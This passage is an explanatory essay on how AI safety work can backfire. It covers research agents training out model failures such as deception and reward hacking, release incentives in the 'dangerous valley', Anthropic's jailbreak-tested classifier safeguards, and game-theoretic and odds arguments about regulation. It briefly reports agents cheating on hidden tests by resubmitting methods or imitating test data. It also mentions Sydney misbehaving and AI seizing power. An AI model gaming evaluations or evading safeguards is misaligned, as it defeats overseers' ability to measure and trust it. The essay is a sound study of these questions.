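The scoring made it hard for a partial fix to win. The researchers used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results by multiplying them and taking a root, so a method that failed to improve even one test result scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability.

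Picking the best of up to 221 attempts favours lucky ones, so the researchers also used a test that the agents had never seen. The top method for every failure beat the untreated model on this test. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence against the worry that a fix found in a small model will fail or reverse in a bigger one, but the original models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest follow-up model had 14 billion.

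On average, the agents' best methods did better than the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who each spent up to eight hours developing one. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, slightly more than the paper reports, while the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

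Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because the agents had cheated. In some, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, or built training data that imitated a test. Any cheating they missed would exaggerate the gains, but cheating is unlikely to explain all of the gains because the tests were hidden.

In an early trial on a much stronger model, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the unfinished version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures, which suggests the approach isn't limited to small models. In the main experiments, though, the agents worked on one failure at a time, guided by a score for that failure alone. Consistency training would have looked like a success to anyone who measured only reward hacking, so a developer who adopts one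 of these methods should also test for the other nine failures.

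## Safer models, wider deployment and badly placed rules

A safeguard can work well inside a model and still leave people less safe, because the company that owns the model may respond by selling it more widely or building a more powerful one. Tests on copies of a model can't detect this because they don't include the company's decisions.

Trammell's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's replies guide its training. RLHF makes models more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have. Trammell offers this only as a possibility. It is hard to test because nobody can see what the same companies would have released without RLHF.

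### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a form of this problem called the dangerous valley. A very unsafe model is too risky for even a selfish developer to release, and a very safe one is good for almost everyone. Between these extremes, releasing a model benefits the developer but harms society, because the developer bears only part of the damage from a disaster.

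Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion and benefit society, including the company, by $30 billion. A disaster would cost society $1,000 billion, but the company can lose at most the $50 billion it is worth. The table gives the expected results in billions of dollars.

| Chance of disaster | Company's result if it releases | Society's result if it releases | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
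| 40% | −10 | −370 | Hold back |
| 15% | +2.5 | −120 | Release |
| 5% | +7.5 | −20 | Release |
| 1% | +9.5 | +20 | Release |

The company releases the model once the chance of disaster is below 20%, but society benefits from the release only if the chance is below 3%. A safeguard that lowers the chance from 40% to 15% is a reversal, leaving society $120 billion worse off because the company would otherwise have held the model back. A further safeguard that lowers the chance from 15% to 5% saves society $100 billion, even though the model is still in the valley between 3% and 20%. The effect of a safeguard therefore depends on whether the company would have released the model without it.

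Making companies pay for the damage they cause would help only up to a point. In this example, the company would share society's 3% limit only if it faced a loss of $333 billion, which is more than it has. Guest and colleagues suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a release. They also suggest restricting access to the largest computing clusters and protecting powerful models from theft, so that fewer organisations could take the risk on everyone's behalf.

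A developer can also enter the valley by mistake, if a safeguard creates a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, or Sydney, which misbehaved blatantly after its release. They think Microsoft could have used RLHF to improve the chatbot's behaviour, but that the world may be better off because it didn't. The failures did little harm, and many people learned from them that AI systems can go wrong. RLHF might have hidden the problem without solving it for more capable models. This resembles the argument for letting small fires burn and has the same weakness, since a visible failure helps only if people act on it. Guest and colleagues still call work on alignment, or making AI systems act as their developers intend, "extremely valuable", and expect that institutions can manage these problems.

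### Are AI companies holding back?

In Trammell's model, safety work backfires if the operator would rather do without the technology than suffer a disaster, and could still gain a lot by using more power. The first condition probably holds for any company with a profitable business to lose.

The second is less certain. If a company already releases everything it can build, as fast as it can, a safeguard can't make it any less cautious, so the safeguard only reduces the risk. Trammell thought most companies were close to this point when he wrote, but he expected them to hold back more once AI offered enormous benefits along with serious dangers. At least one company has since held back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because of the risk of misuse.

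The gains from more capable AI also seem far from any limit. A reckless pilot saves a few minutes, but a company with a more capable model can sell it for jobs that no earlier model could do. Anthropic reported that its next model, Claude Fable 5, outperformed its older ones by the most on the longest and most complex tasks. Computing capacity limits how widely a company can deploy a model, but only temporarily, because companies can buy more computers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it planned to stop including the model in subscriptions after two weeks unless it had spare capacity.

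How well companies perceive the risk is mostly a matter of opinion. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, gave his in a July 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that too many players in AI don't want to slow down and don't believe in the risks, and that some may not care. Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, because his wife is Anthropic's president and his view of its rivals supports the company's decision to keep competing with them.

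If he is right about a company, safeguards are unlikely to make that company more reckless, because it wasn't holding back out of fear. A company that takes the danger seriously but overestimates its safeguards is more worrying.

The computer engineer Wei Dai makes a related argument, which Anthony DiGiovanni quotes in *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how AI safety work can backfire. Dai distinguishes problems that company leaders and officials can easily see from those they are likely to miss. If leaders won't release a model while it has an obvious fault, fixing that fault brings the release forward and leaves researchers less time to deal with the hidden ones. Suppose researchers need three years to fix a model's hidden fault. If they fix its obvious fault in the first year, the company releases the model with the hidden fault still in it, whereas if the obvious fault also takes three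 years, both are fixed before release. But if leaders would have released the model despite the obvious fault, fixing it makes everyone safer.

Trammell's model also has only one company. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* analyses a race in which each competitor can gain speed by giving up safety, and a disaster would harm them all. Under most assumptions, making a small lead more likely to decide the winner either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. Information about rivals' abilities can reduce the danger, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, or increase it, because those who learn that they are close have more reason to cut corners. A rule that requires companies to publish their models' abilities could therefore have either effect.

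### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it said it hoped to offer equally powerful models to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the group that already had Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, went on general sale.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect a request related to hacking, biology or chemistry, for example, a less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would reliably get past the safeguards, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic acknowledged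 that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

Anthropic used the same arrangement for its next versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, "which allows us to make it available to all users". Organisations that want to use Mythos for security or biomedical research have to apply. Governments have also limited access, with directives that forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier versions of both models (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*).

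Anthropic says that safeguards led it to release a model more widely, a process that took about two months. Wider access was the stated purpose of the safeguards, so it isn't a revenge effect in itself. It would become one if more people misused the model than would have if Anthropic had kept it restricted.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 of the new users try to use Fable for a serious cyberattack and the safeguards stop 99% of them. Ten succeed, compared with perhaps none while only approved organisations had access. Total harm could still be lower if all ten would have managed the attack with another company's model, or if the defenders used their two-month head start to repair the software that attackers would have targeted. The release is good evidence that safeguards can lead to wider access, but not that they increased the danger.

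### When a weak rule lowers safety

Regulation can prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model, but a badly placed rule can backfire too. Many AI laws and bills distinguish the company that builds a general-purpose model from those that adapt it for particular jobs. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how regulating only the adapted products could make products less safe. That approach may seem sensible because a medical screening tool can do more harm than a grammar checker.

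They call the builder the generalist and the adapter the specialist. The two companies and the regulator act in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and decides how safe to make it.
4. The specialist adapts it and can make it safer.
5. The companies share the revenue. If either has pulled out, neither earns anything.

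In the simplest version, customers pay for safety, so revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, which makes each further improvement more expensive. If the generalist brings safety to *a*, the specialist raises it to *b* and they divide the revenue equally, then

generalist's gain = *b*/2 − *a*²

specialist's gain = *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²

Without any rule, the specialist does best by adding 0.25, whatever the generalist has done. The generalist also does best by adding 0.25, so final safety is 0.5.

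Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies were already achieving. The generalist can stop working on safety, because the specialist will still have to reach 0.49. Doing all the work leaves the specialist with a gain of only about 0.005, but that is better than pulling out and earning nothing. The generalist's gain rises from 0.19 to 0.245 because it no longer pays for safety. The specialist has no reason to exceed the minimum, so final safety falls to 0.49.

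The table shows the results of this and other rules, using the same formulas and an equal division of revenue.

| Rule | Generalist's level (*a*) | Final safety (*b*) | Generalist's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
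| Generalist must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Any safety minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers the product's safety to that minimum. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by carrying on as before. Above 0.5, the rule requires more safety than the companies would have provided, so it can't make the product less safe. A strict rule on the specialist alone makes the product safer, but it takes away the specialist's entire profit.

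Laufer and colleagues proved that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire. They also let the companies choose the division after hearing the rule. With a minimum of 0.49, the division that maximises their combined gain gives the generalist about 88% of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49. In 49,686 simulated games where companies invest in performance as well as safety, rules again backfired when they were slightly too weak and fell mainly on the specialist.

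### Why both companies can gain from a stricter rule

In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would with no rule. A voluntary agreement to do the same would fail because the specialist would have a reason to break it. Once the generalist has raised safety to 0.5, the specialist can add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5. This raises the specialist's gain from 0.25 to 0.31 and lowers the generalist's to 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. The generalist can foresee this, so it never makes the first investment. A rule that binds both companies removes the problem, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

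These results depend on customers paying for safety. If they don't, neither company invests in safety without a rule, and even a weak rule is an improvement. This may be more realistic for dangers that mostly threaten people other than the customers, such as an AI system that helps someone make a weapon. In the model, a weak rule backfires only where the market already provides more safety than the rule requires.

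The model also exaggerates how easily a generalist can leave safety to others. A real generalist sells to many specialists and often directly to the public, so it would lose customers by releasing an unsafe AI model. Some faults are hard for a specialist to fix. The paper is therefore best read as a warning about where to place a rule. It has no data on how often real AI rules backfire, and it doesn't support the idea that no rules would be safer than well-designed ones.

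### Is AI safety work more likely to help than harm?

AI safety work can backfire in so many ways that some people in the field doubt anyone can be confident of doing good. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said that the chance of a project having a positive effect is probably less than one percentage point from 50%. A successful alignment method might displace a better one, give people false confidence or help a dictator control an AI system. Measures that make it harder for AI to seize power may also make it easier for a small group of people to do so.

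He was talking about the effects of single projects over billions of years. On that scale, he said, the effect of giving out bed nets to prevent malaria is almost as uncertain. For effects over the next few decades, he was more open to odds of 60 to 40. He also thought that doubling all work on AI safety would have better odds than 51 to 49, because individual mistakes would partly cancel out.

This is correct if the mistakes are independent. If 2,500 projects each have a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, together they have about an 84% chance of doing more good than harm. With 10,000 projects, the chance is 98%. But if they all share a mistake, such as encouraging companies to release dangerous models too soon, adding projects doesn't help.

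Odds of 51 to 49 are also little help in judging whether a project is worthwhile. By the break-even formula, it is worth doing if the possible loss is less than 1.04 times the possible gain, so the answer depends almost entirely on the sizes of the gain and loss.

In June 2026 Schmied, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, published a list of ways AI safety work could do harm. Bad regulation could make things worse, and activism could turn people against the cause. Attempts to control AI systems could create a hostile relationship with them, or harm them if they can suffer. Safety research can also speed up AI development. Schmied notes that concern about safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now building the most powerful models.

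The list is useful to anyone planning a project, but it includes no estimates of how likely or how large each harm is. Like Tenner's files of cuttings, it can't show how often the harm outweighs the benefit. Its most striking example also leaves out what would have happened otherwise, and other companies might have built equally powerful models at about the same time. Not every item is a revenge effect, since harm to AI systems is only a side effect unless the project was also meant to protect them.

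DiGiovanni goes further than Karnofsky. In *Quotes*, he doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to say whether a measure is positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary choice. This is different from putting the odds at exactly 50%, because with even odds and equal amounts at stake, any small extra benefit would make the measure worth taking. But if you can only say that its net effect lies between 100 units of harm and 100 units of good, one more unit of good changes the range to between −99 and 101, and you still can't tell whether to go ahead.

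The dispute over concentrated power shows why this objection is serious. DiGiovanni quotes the interviewer Rob Wiblin as saying that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at between one in 1,000 and one in two. Suppose a measure would cut that chance by a tenth but raise the chance of an equally bad dictatorship by one percentage point. If the chance of losing control is 50%, the measure removes five percentage points of risk and adds one. If it is 0.1%, the measure removes a hundredth of a point and still adds one. The measure does more good than harm only if the chance of losing control is above 10%, and the estimates Wiblin describes fall on both sides of that figure.

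But the same uncertainty applies to abandoning safety work, so DiGiovanni's argument doesn't favour doing less of it. The argument is also much weaker when applied to narrower goals, because researchers can measure whether a training method makes a model less deceptive even if they can't tell how that will affect the distant future.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, had answered similar worries some years earlier. He agreed that about half of all well-intentioned actions probably make the world worse in hindsight. He also listed ways his own research could have done so, including by letting developers profit from dangerous AI and so encouraging them to build it. But he thought foreseeable harms rarely outweigh the benefits of a serious project, unless the project was predictably pointless to begin with. He saw a bigger danger that the work would make no difference.

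Christiano argues mainly from proportions. Suppose 100,000 people are making AI more powerful and 1,000 are making it safer. If one of the 1,000 also advances AI's power half as much as a typical member of the larger group, that person adds 0.0005% to the work on power and 0.1% to the work on safety, a share 200 times as large. Someone replied that safety researchers might have disproportionate influence if they understood something important about AI that the rest of the field had missed.

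RLHF is a good example of that objection, because a small group of researchers developed a method that companies then used to turn language models into popular products. Counting people also doesn't capture a safeguard's effect on whether a company releases a model. Christiano himself made exceptions for attempts to gain political power and for fields such as biosecurity, where it seems easier to make things worse than better. His argument works well for a typical research project that adds a little to knowledge about safety, but less well for Anthropic's classifiers, which changed who could use the company's most capable model.
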